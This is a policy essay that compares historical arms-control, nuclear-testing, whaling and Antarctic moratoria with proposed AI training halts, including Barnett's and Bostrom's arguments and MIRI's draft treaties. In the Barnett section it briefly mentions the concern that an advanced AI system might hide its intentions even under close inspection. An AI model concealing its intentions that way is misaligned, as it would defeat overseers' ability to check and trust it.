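The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleship fleets of five powers. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the parties also agreed to build no new battleships for ten years.

Competition moved to cruisers because the treaty limited their size and guns but not their number. In the London Naval Treaty of April 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan set limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. It also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and required a conference in 1935 to negotiate a replacement.

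Any party could end the Washington treaty on 31 December 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. Its navy had already begun to prepare by building cruisers with 6-inch guns in mountings that could later take 8-inch ones, and support ships that shipyards could quickly convert into aircraft carriers. In the autumn of 1934 the naval staff had also asked for designs for a battleship far above the treaty's 35,000-ton limit.

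The conference opened in London in December 1935. Japan demanded the same upper limit as Britain and the United States. Both refused, and the Japanese delegation left on 15 January 1936. Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty that March. It limited the size of ships and guns but not the number of ships, and it allowed larger guns if Japan stayed out, which it did.

Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the old treaties ended. It had ordered them the previous July, which the treaties allowed because they restricted building but not design or purchasing. The United States laid down its first new battleship in October 1937. Japan began the *Yamato* in November, which at about 64,000 tons was nearly twice the old limit.

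Japan wanted a larger fleet regardless of the expiry date, and its government wanted parity so badly that it would probably have left a permanent treaty too. But because the date was fixed, every navy knew when to have its designs finished and its shipyards free. The two years' notice also helped Japan's rivals, who knew the limits were ending and could plan their own ships. An AI developer could legally prepare in the same way, by buying chips and designing a training run to start on the first permitted day.

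### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from the start of talks on a permanent ban. He also offered to renew the suspension a year at a time if the talks made progress and the Soviet Union refrained from testing. The talks began in Geneva on 31 October. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November and then stopped. Neither government had signed a treaty, and there were no inspectors.

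The renewals soon became shorter. In August 1959 Eisenhower extended the suspension of nuclear tests by only two months, to the end of the year. On 29 December he declared that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, but promised to announce any resumption in advance. The Soviet Union had said it would not test unless the Western powers did. The moratorium then had no end date and lasted another twenty months.

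In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that nuclear tests would resume that autumn. The Soviet government announced this at the end of August and carried out the first test on 1 September. By early November it had set off more than fifty devices, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States carried out a small underground test within two weeks of the first Soviet one, but did not begin a major series in the atmosphere until April 1962. In March 1962, President Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

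The side that had prepared gained almost eight months, which would be a long lead in AI. But the surprise came when the halt no longer had a renewal date, so the case is poor evidence that deadlines cause such races. It suggests that an informal halt without inspections is dangerous whether or not it has an end date.

### New START and the year after

New START, which took effect on 5 February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments used their single permitted extension in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, which moved the final date to February 2026. They did not negotiate a successor in those five years.

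The treaty weakened long before that date. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the numerical limits. By March it had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*).

To meet New START's limits, the US Air Force converted some B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons. In August 2024, eighteen months before the treaty's expiry, it estimated that restoring their nuclear role would cost only $4.5 million, as Albon (2024) reports in *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*.

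President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump turned him down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, February 2026) described a reported handshake deal in which both sides would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked.

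Those six months passed without a new agreement. In July Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said Washington was not yet talking about adding warheads, but had confirmed that it was ready to use its spare capacity and refit some of its aircraft (Vesti, *Гатилов: СНВ-3 не был продлен в феврале из-за позиции Вашингтона*, 2026). A source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that by August there was no dialogue at all and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

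On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. But Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts, as the Arms Control Association notes in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

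The US position somewhat resembles that of the small coalition in Battaglini and Harstad's model, which prefers not to commit for long while an important country is outside. But China has little reason to join. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). In the model, the coalition's members sign a short treaty while they wait, whereas the United States and Russia now have no treaty.

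Outsiders have seen no sudden build-up in the ten months since, but that is a short time in which to expand a nuclear arsenal, and now that inspections and data exchanges have ended, they might miss the early stages. AI developers could react much faster, since they would only need to start a new training run on chips they already owned.

### How much capacity could build up during a halt

Suppose a treaty limits the size of training runs but not the number of chips. If the total computing power of the world's AI chips doubles every year, it grows 32-fold in five years. If a developer keeps the same share of that computing power, and the largest legal run took it 100 days at the start, the same run would take about three days at the end. If the halt then lapsed, the developer could spend 100 days on a run 32 times as large.

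Recent growth has been faster than this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in early 2026 that total AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would be about 390 times larger after five years. A halt would probably slow the growth, because developers would lose one of their main reasons to buy chips. But they would still need chips to run existing models for customers, so the stock would keep growing even if nobody was preparing for the end of the halt.

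Better algorithms add to the total. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models falls roughly threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, in five years. Users would benefit from this progress gradually, since developers can apply better algorithms to training runs below the ceiling, whereas the extra chips would all become available for training at once when the halt ended.

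The table compares several five-year halts, each of which starts with a ceiling set at the largest training run developers can manage at the time. In the stepped versions, the ceiling doubles at the end of each of the first four years, so in the fifth year it is 16 times its starting level.

| Growth in chips and rule on training | Jump in the largest run when the halt lapses | Total increase since the start, with better algorithms |
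|---|---|---|
| Chips double yearly, fixed ceiling | 32 times | About 7,800 times |
| Chips grow 3.3-fold yearly, fixed ceiling | About 390 times | About 95,000 times |
| Chip stock capped at its starting level | None | 243 times |
| Chips double yearly, stepped ceiling | 2 times | About 7,800 times |
| Chips grow 3.3-fold yearly, stepped ceiling | About 24 times | About 95,000 times |

These figures are only illustrations. Algorithmic progress might be slower under a halt, because researchers often need large experiments to find out which ideas work. If it fell to 1.5-fold a year, the factor of 243 would shrink to less than 8. But if governments set the ceiling well below what developers could already train, the jump at the end would be proportionally larger.

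Without a halt, developers would also have reached the larger runs, but one generation at a time, so they and outside researchers could have studied each system before developers trained the next. A fixed ceiling that lapses after five years removes those intermediate systems, so researchers would have studied only much smaller systems before facing the larger one. Extending the halt by two years would raise the jump from 32-fold to 128-fold if chips kept doubling each year, so each renewal gives cautious governments more reason to fear expiry.

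Capping the stock of chips would prevent the jump, but it would also hold back the AI services that people already use, because they run on the same chips as training. Inspectors would have to count chips as well as watch for large runs. A stepped ceiling avoids these problems but permits larger models every year. If the steps are smaller than the growth in chips, as in the last row, spare capacity still builds up.

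Developers who want to be ready to train as soon as a halt expires must start building data centres before then. Finke cites Epoch AI figures showing that the fastest expansion of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one takes twelve months. Under a five-year halt, an unusually large number of data centres under construction in year four would suggest that someone expects the halt to lapse.

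### Preparation without a deadline

Parties can also prepare under an open-ended halt if they think it will be lifted, as the Soviet Union did in 1961. In 1963, the United States joined a treaty with no end date that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, but its military chiefs supported the treaty only on condition that the country stayed ready to resume testing in the atmosphere. Developers would accumulate chips for running existing models under either default, so the figures in the table apply whether parties vote to lift the halt or it lapses.

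A known expiry date makes it cheaper to hold chips in reserve for training. Suppose idle chips lose a third of their value every year as better ones appear. If a government buys chips one year before a halt is certain to expire, they will still have two-thirds of their value when it does. If the halt instead has no end date and a 10 percent chance of being lifted each year, chips bought today will on average retain only a sixth of their value when training resumes. If the yearly chance is 50 percent, they will retain half. A fixed date therefore makes stockpiling much cheaper than it would be under an open-ended halt that looks likely to last, but only somewhat cheaper than under one that everyone expects to end soon.

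Some parties would also have little desire to lift an open-ended halt. *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) reports that when Trump raised the possibility of new nuclear tests in 2025, experts warned that other countries would follow and could catch up with American knowledge. A country that leads in AI might likewise oppose resuming training because others could catch up, unless it also had the most spare chips.

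Even a halt with no expiry date can create a deadline if it has a withdrawal clause, because a government that plans to leave knows its own date before anyone else does. If it could leave on four months' notice, it might finish its data centres before giving notice. Inspectors would therefore need to monitor chip stocks and construction from the start.

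## Bans that stay in force until a vote lifts them

A ban with no expiry date can stay in force after the reasons governments gave for it no longer apply. Governments adopted the ban on commercial whaling in 1982 as a temporary measure and promised to reassess it by 1990. It is still in force, although they have disagreed for more than thirty years about whether the danger to whales has passed.

### The whaling moratorium

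The International Whaling Commission, which works under a 1946 treaty, sets catch limits in a binding annex called the Schedule. Changing the Schedule takes three-quarters of the votes cast. In July 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985–86 season. The new paragraph, 10(e), had no end date. It required the commission to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and to "consider modification of this provision and the establishment of other catch limits".

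This was a persistence default. The commission had to consider new limits by 1990, but the limit would stay at zero unless three-quarters of those voting agreed on another number.

Many supporters of the moratorium nevertheless described it as temporary. *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) collects their statements. Britain said in 1981 that it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban", and Spain called the 1982 proposal a temporary interruption. Joji Morishita, a Japanese official who later chaired the commission, wrote the article to argue for whaling, but the statements come from the commission's records.

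Members of the International Whaling Commission could exempt themselves from its ban on commercial whaling by objecting in time. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did so, according to the commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru soon withdrew its objection. Japan withdrew in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. Norway kept its objection and still hunts whales commercially.

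### A safe quota method and an unchanged ban

The commission's scientific committee spent about eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a method for setting safe quotas. It works from estimates of whale numbers and records of past catches, allows for large errors in both, and gives a quota of zero to any stock that seems to be below 54 percent of its original size. A leading member of the committee thought almost all the world's fisheries would have to close if held to the same standard. Some minke whale stocks were large enough to meet it.

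The committee recommended the method unanimously. In 1993 the commission praised the work but did not adopt it. The committee's chairman, the British scientist Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. He wrote that the reasons for not adopting it "were nothing to do with science" and asked what the point was of having a scientific committee if the commission could treat its unanimous advice with contempt.

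In 1994 the commission adopted the method, but it would not use it or lift the moratorium until members also agreed on a system of inspectors and observers (International Whaling Commission, *The 'moratorium'*). Members met more than 40 times to negotiate this system. By 2007 they had reached an impasse, according to a research institute's record of a later meeting (IISD, *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018*, 2018).

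Each side blamed the other. Morishita says that whenever the whaling countries accepted a condition, their opponents added a new one. The opponents said that the whaling countries resisted international observers and refused to pay for enforcement. The opponents had good reason to insist on inspection, because Russian scientists revealed in the 1990s that Soviet fleets had killed about 180,000 whales without reporting them. But in 1994 the commission created a sanctuary around Antarctica in which commercial whaling is forbidden however many whales there are. Better inspection would not have satisfied the governments that wanted the sanctuary.

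### Majorities on both sides

In 2006 the International Whaling Commission resolved, by one vote, that its moratorium on commercial whaling was "no longer necessary". Resolutions need only a simple majority and are not binding, so the ban stayed in force. By 2018 the majority had shifted, and the commission voted 40 to 27 to reaffirm the moratorium in a resolution called the Florianópolis Declaration.

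Under a three-quarters rule, neither majority could have changed the default. If the moratorium had been due to lapse in 2018 unless three-quarters of the voters renewed it, it would have lapsed, because its 40 supporters had only 60 percent of the votes.

Keeping the ban by default also made compromise less attractive. In 2010 the commission's chair and vice-chair proposed a ten-year truce, under which the moratorium would have stayed in the Schedule while Japan, Norway and Iceland hunted fewer whales under the commission's control. Japan said it had agreed to cut its Antarctic quota from 935 whales to 200 by 2020, but it rejected a demand to end the hunt by a fixed date. Morishita thinks many governments preferred no deal because anti-whaling voters would have punished them for a compromise. If talks failed, they kept a ban that was popular at home, though it did not control the whaling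 that continued.

In September 2018, Japan proposed a new committee to recommend quotas for stocks that scientists judged healthy, and a treaty amendment to let a simple majority change the Schedule. Australia and others replied that this meant a return to commercial whaling. New Zealand rejected the complaint that the commission had failed to set catch limits, pointing out that it had set them at zero. India suggested a two-thirds majority as a compromise.

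Japan's package lost by 27 votes to 41, with two abstentions. It fell short even of the simple majority that Japan wanted to introduce, so by 2018 the voting rule was no longer the main obstacle to lifting the ban.

Members could reach three-quarters when they wanted to, and at the same meeting they did so on whaling by Indigenous communities. Communities in Alaska, Greenland and elsewhere may hunt whales for their own use, but their quotas used to end unless the commission renewed them, and in 2012 it had refused to approve Greenland's. The commission now voted 58 to 7 to renew such quotas automatically every six years, as long as scientists advised that the hunts did not harm the stocks.

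### Two readings of the moratorium

The campaign group EIA holds that the ban on commercial whaling prevented the extinction of several species and let some populations recover. EIA's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) reports that more than 44,000 whales have been killed since 1986 despite the ban. Whalers killed more than that in a single year in the 1960s, when the annual catch came close to 70,000. The ban was not the only cause of the improvement, because the International Whaling Commission had already protected blue and humpback whales in the 1960s and demand for whale products was falling. But earlier quotas had failed to stop the collapse of one species after another, which was a good reason not to trust a new quota system too quickly.

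The whaling countries answer that the commission broke a promise. Morishita argues that paragraph 10(e) almost amounts to instructions for resuming the hunt: stop, count the whales, then set new limits. Liberia's delegate complained in 2018 of blind adherence to a halt that was supposed to be temporary. Four years later some members proposed returning to the talks on inspection. The commission had made finishing this work a condition for lifting the ban, but a campaign briefing, AWI's *2022* (2022), opposed the proposal, arguing that it would defy the non-binding Florianópolis Declaration.

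Both readings are partly right. The ban probably protected depleted species. The promised review probably had little chance of reopening the hunt for abundant ones, because many governments had come to oppose whaling on moral grounds. Those governments did not clearly break the rules, since the text required them only to "consider" other limits.

An AI halt could persist in the same way. If the text only required the parties to consider lifting the halt once researchers had met a safety standard, governments that had come to value it for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, could keep voting against lifting it.

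### Leaving when the votes are not there

A member of the whaling commission may leave on 30 June if it gives notice by 1 January. Japan announced its departure on 26 December 2018, three months after losing the vote, and resumed commercial whaling on 1 July 2019. It now hunts in its own waters and has stopped hunting in the Antarctic, where it had been taking 333 minke whales a year under scientific research permits. Mongabay's *Japan resumes commercial whale hunting* (2019) reported that the government was spending $46 million a year on whaling subsidies and that Japanese consumers had lost interest in the meat.

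Iceland had not objected to the moratorium in time, so it left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation exempting it from the ban. Some members refused to recognize the reservation, but Iceland resumed whaling in 2006. According to *Iceland towards ban on whaling* (Williams, 2026), its government now plans a bill in February 2027 to ban commercial whaling permanently, which would leave Norway and Japan as the only countries still hunting whales commercially.

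The pro-whaling countries that stayed in the International Whaling Commission have not persuaded it to lift its ban on commercial whaling. At the commission's 2026 meeting, Antigua and Barbuda led another attempt to reopen the way to commercial whaling, but it was dropped on the last day (Kessler 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty had far more serious consequences. North Korea gave the required three months' notice in March 1993, after inspectors asked to see two sites it had not declared, and suspended the notice in June with one day left. On 10 January 2003 it ended the suspension and said it would leave the treaty the next day.

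The other parties have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was valid, and they did very little about it at the time. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal only after the country tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, when it already had the plutonium to make more.

Japan's exit mostly affected whales near Japan, and the moratorium stayed in force. A training halt would be closer to the nuclear case, because one capable country outside it could create the danger the others joined to prevent.

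### The Antarctic mining ban

Negotiators can make leaving much harder, as they did in the Madrid Protocol of 1991, an environmental agreement attached to the Antarctic Treaty. Article 7 of the protocol forbids any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. The ban has no expiry date, although news reports sometimes say that it expires in 2048.

The Antarctic Treaty's environmental protocol took effect on 14 January 1998. Decisions about Antarctica are made by the consultative parties, which are the treaty's original members and other countries that do substantial research there. Under Article 25, they can amend the protocol at any time if all of them agree. From January 2048, fifty years after it took effect, any one of them can also demand a review conference, where an amendment can be adopted without unanimous support. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences,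 by contrast, can't adopt amendments.

Three obstacles would remain:

- **The vote.** An amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including three-quarters of the 26 countries that were consultative parties in 1991, which means at least 20 of them.
- **Ratification.** It takes effect only after three-quarters of the consultative parties have ratified it, including all 26 of the 1991 group. Any one of those governments can therefore stop it.
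- **A replacement.** The mining ban continues unless a binding set of rules is in force for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. The conference could not simply repeal Article 7.

In 1991 the United States objected to a draft that would have let a single country block change forever, and it obtained an exit clause. If an amendment adopted by a conference has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and leave the protocol two years later. The earliest possible exit by this route is 2053. A government can use this route only if it first wins the vote at the conference, and the protocol has no general withdrawal clause.

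An AI halt could copy the Antarctic mining ban's requirement for replacement rules, so that the parties could lift the ceiling only once rules for larger training runs were in force. But the Antarctic ban has not yet faced much pressure, because mining there would be extremely expensive and few companies have shown interest. AI companies would want to resume training from the first day.

### Barnett's argument that a pause would be extended

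In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who has since co-founded a company that works on automating jobs, estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of legal restrictions with no fixed end date that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He argued that one way this could happen is for governments to impose a temporary pause and then keep extending it.

Many people worry that an advanced AI system might hide its intentions even from close inspection. Barnett doubted that developers, if required to prove that a system was not doing this, could manage it in decades, let alone in six months. In the meantime, he argued, spare chips and better algorithms would accumulate, and governments that feared a sudden jump in capability would put off lifting the ban again.

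This is a good argument against requiring proof of safety to lift a halt with a persistence default. It applies less to a halt that governments could lift when the risk seemed acceptable, the standard they usually apply to new medicines and aircraft. It also leaves out what governments would lose by waiting. Most members of the whaling commission gave up nothing by keeping the moratorium, since they had no whaling industry, while every government in an AI halt would give up something valuable each year.

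Barnett himself thought a long pause would be very hard to sustain, because any country that broke it could become immensely rich. He concluded that sustaining one might require something like a world government with intrusive surveillance. The two parts of his case are in tension, because if defection is that tempting, a halt is more likely to collapse than to become permanent, unless governments first build the powerful enforcement system he feared.

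Barnett supported his case by listing earlier pauses that governments or scientists soon lifted and others that became lasting bans. The outcomes are more mixed than this division suggests.

| Pause | Barnett's description | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research, 1974 | Quickly lifted | Scientists ended it at a conference in 1975, and US safety guidelines followed in 1976 |
| US funding for research that makes viruses more dangerous, 2014 | Quickly lifted | The government lifted it in 2017 with a new review process, but ordered another pause in 2025 |
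| Genetic screening, 2013 | Quickly lifted | The US regulator stopped one company's health reports and began approving them again in 2015 |
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1958 | Became a lasting ban | It collapsed in 1961, and the 1963 treaty was a new agreement |
| Human cloning | Became a lasting ban | Many countries forbid it, but no binding worldwide treaty does |
| Inherited changes to human genes | Became a lasting ban | Many countries forbid them, but Britain allowed a limited form in 2015 to prevent inherited disease |
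| German nuclear power, 2011 | Temporary, then extended | A three-month suspension led to a phase-out that ended in 2023 |

The nuclear test moratorium is the only international halt on the list, and it did not last. Germany fits Barnett's argument better, but its parliament had already voted for a nuclear phase-out in 2002 and reversed course only a few months before the Fukushima accident. The suspension after the accident gave the earlier majority for a phase-out a chance to return.

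The pauses that ended quickly covered research that scientists badly wanted to do and that rules could make safer. By contrast, cloning and inherited gene changes faced moral objections and had few powerful supporters. AI has powerful supporters, but nobody has yet written rules that would satisfy its critics. The seven hand-picked cases show that "temporary" pauses often end but sometimes last, though they can't show which of these factors matters more.

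### Bostrom on the cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts such deaths as a harm of waiting, because superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might prevent them. At that rate, a one-year delay would result in up to 62 million more deaths, if the systems turned out to be safe and the cures came at once.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without it, and 1,400 years if it gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33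 percent.

Governments can also wait while researchers reduce the risk. Let p be the current risk, r the yearly rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate with it (1/1,400). Bostrom's solution implies that waiting longer is worthwhile as long as

r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁.

The left side is the risk that another year of research removes, and the right side reflects the deaths that happen during that year. To justify waiting, research has to cut the risk by about 2 percentage points a year if p is 20 percent, or about 1.2 points if p is 50 percent.

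In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the recommended delay depends heavily on the assumptions. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, launching at once is best, because waiting achieves so little. If people also discount future years of life at 3 percent, the best delay in that case becomes 29 years. If research makes no progress at all, the same discounting changes the recommendation from launching at once to never launching.

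These models count only people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays can be best if future generations count too, as his own work from 2003 argued. Instead of a training halt, he favours letting developers move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then having them wait some months or a few years before fully deploying it. He argues that researchers would learn much more from studying the real system than from working without it. This assumes that developers can contain such a system while they study it, which supporters of a halt doubt.

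Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Work may move to secret military programmes or to less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms may accumulate. A brief pause may also become what he calls a "de facto permaban".

Bostrom thinks an international ban is especially likely to become permanent because, if enforcement works, AI development cannot continue anywhere. When a leading company pauses alone, its rivals eventually catch up and the pause ends. He compares the parties to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. The people in charge may also keep changing, and each new group may have its own reasons to wait.

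Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless one dominant power or an international body had wide discretion over the timing. He is more open to an agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a finite period, with inspectors checking that their largest AI centres are idle.

How long a halt with a persistence default lasts therefore depends largely on how easily the United States and China can leave it. Japan left the whaling commission for the sake of an industry that needed subsidies to survive, and the rewards for leaving an AI halt would be far greater. It seems quite possible that a halt would last ten years longer than it should. It would become permanent only if both countries continued to prefer it or lost the power to leave.

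### Whether a lasting halt could be reversed

Supporters of a halt reply that keeping it too long is the less serious mistake, because a later generation can lift a halt but nobody can undo a catastrophe that kills everyone. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, as Bostrom notes.

The reply holds only if someone is able and willing to lift the halt. The International Whaling Commission has always had the legal power to set new quotas, but in forty years it has not had the votes to do so. The reply also requires that the halt last until it is lifted, that no other disaster happen in the meantime, and that ending the halt not cause a dangerous jump in capability. Even then, it applies only to humanity as a whole, because for people who die waiting for a cure, the delay is as irreversible as a catastrophe.

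Suppose that resuming training now carries a 10 percent risk of extinction. A halt would reduce the risk to 2 percent if training later resumed, but there is a 30 percent chance that nobody ever lifts it. With the halt, the overall risk of extinction from AI is 1.4 percent, which is 8.6 points lower. The halt is worthwhile if a permanent ban would be less than about 29 percent as bad as extinction. Someone who expects a permanent ban to mean slower growth and fewer cures would accept those odds, but someone who thinks most of humanity's future depends on superintelligence would not.

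## The terms written into proposals for an AI halt

How likely a halt is to outlast its purpose depends partly on who can end it. Most proposals from researchers and campaigners would keep the halt in force until somebody decides to lift it, but they differ on who makes that decision and on what a government would have to do to leave.

### Two versions of the MIRI draft

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that argues that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. MIRI has published two versions, which would put different governments in charge of the halt.

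The earlier draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book and is written as a treaty for all states (the "web draft" below). The later draft is an agreement led by the United States and China (the "US–China draft"), and appears in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The version that Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026 still centres on a coalition led by those two countries.

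Both drafts have unlimited duration. They forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under supervision, and smaller ones freely. Some models that existed in 2025 took more computation to train than the ceiling allows, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

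The parties would hold a review conference every three years, but the halt would continue whatever happened there. Both drafts therefore keep the halt in force by default.

The drafts differ over who can change the rules. The web draft creates an agency with a fifteen-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat, and ten elected members serve two-year terms. The Executive Council takes most decisions by majority, and no member has a veto. In the US–China draft, the Executive Council starts with only the United States and China, and both must agree to any decision. They could admit others, but MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) accepts that the two might remain the only members.

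### Loosening the halt without lifting it

Under the web draft, ending the ban would be extremely difficult because any one state, however small, could keep it in force indefinitely. A third of the parties must support an amendment before it is formally considered, and then every party must accept it. If the Executive Council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

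Raising the training limit is much easier, because it doesn't require an amendment. The agency's director proposes a new limit, and the Council approves it by a majority of the members present and voting. A meeting needs only ten members, so six votes could be enough to raise the limit, even if the United States and China both voted against it.

If one government refused ever to lift the halt and the Council responded by raising the limit tenfold each year, the limit would rise from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations in three years. According to MIRI, only about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025. The halt would still be law, but it would no longer stop most of the training it was meant to stop.

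Opponents could object that such an increase amounted to an amendment, which the web draft requires for "fundamental revisions" to the purpose of an article. They could also cite its first article, which separately forbids work that materially advances towards superintelligence. But disputes go to the Executive Council, so the majority that had raised the limit would also judge the complaint.

The director may be a bigger obstacle. Appointing or dismissing one takes two-thirds of the Council, or ten votes if all fifteen members take part. If only the director can propose a new limit, as the web draft seems to intend, a cautious director could block a limit that a majority of eight or nine members supports. An exemption for one kind of project, such as medical AI, also needs a two-thirds vote, while a higher limit for everybody needs only a majority, so supporters of a blocked exemption might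 push for a general increase instead.

In the US–China draft, neither country could raise the limit without the other's agreement. Together they could amend any article or end the halt for everyone, while the remaining parties could only send them recommendations. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects where power over AI lies. It is realistic, since a halt that either country rejected would probably fail. But other governments would have to accept inspections and limits without a vote on when these will end.

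Both drafts also contain a minor expiry default for urgent changes to the training limits. The director can make such a change immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but it lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Suppose researchers discover a method that makes runs of 10²⁴ operations dangerous, and the director lowers the limit to 10²³. A majority could make the new limit permanent under the web draft, whereas either country could restore the old one under the US–China draft by withholding its approval.

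A fixed limit on training computation becomes looser as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, the parties would have to cut the limit by the same proportion to keep the halt equally strict. The limit would reach 10²², the level below which developers need no approval, in a little over four years. Both drafts restrict research on better algorithms to prevent this loosening. If the restrictions failed, a government that wanted a looser halt could get one under the US–China draft by vetoing every cut.

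The other government would have a way to respond, at least for a few years. Under the US–China draft, any run above 10²² operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either government could therefore refuse every such run, which would in practice lower the ceiling to a hundredth of the official limit without a vote. The web draft instead lets a developer go ahead with a run if the agency does not respond within thirty days, although the agency can extend that deadline.

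Unlimited duration is therefore a poor guide to how strict either halt would be after five years. Under the web draft, strictness would depend mostly on a changing majority of the Council. Under the US–China draft, it would depend on which government was more willing to use its veto and on how well the research restrictions worked.

### Leaving, and giving up the chips

Both MIRI drafts let a government withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, send away or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The government must also give up its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could respond with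 sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

The annotations in If Anyone Builds It acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses of earlier treaties. The terms are meant to make an attack on the departing country less likely to be necessary. They would also remove the main reason to leave, because a government that wanted to train larger models would lose the means to do it.

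A government with few chips would lose little by complying. The United States or China would have to shut down much of the AI that its companies and citizens already use, so it would almost never leave if it meant to obey the clause. But a great power determined to resume training would probably keep its chips, and other governments would have to decide whether to confront it. MIRI acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. Against a great power, the clause would mainly provide a year's warning and a legal basis for punishment.

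Such serious consequences for leaving might also deter governments from joining. MIRI responds that countries outside the halt would be worse off, because members would deny them AI chips. This gives countries that import their chips a strong incentive to join, but the incentive is much weaker for the United States and China, because the coalition that would exclude them would not exist until they had agreed to create it.

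MIRI suggests several ways to make the surrender of chips easier to enforce. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's data centres. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. The parties could also move important data centres to third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. Each measure would make leaving harder, but would also give foreign governments power over AI services that hospitals and businesses depended on. A government might fear that its rival would use that power in an unrelated dispute.

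### Whether MIRI's draft has an exit plan

Some people who want slower AI development complain that MIRI's draft has no exit plan. They support a rival proposal, Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes it as a treaty to slow the AI race while still advancing research on how to align and control AI. In online discussions of MIRI's draft, supporters of Plan A argued that the draft's restrictions on AI research would also slow the safety work that has to succeed before the halt can end, giving the halt more time to collapse. One of them said that halts of this sort had often broken down in war games.

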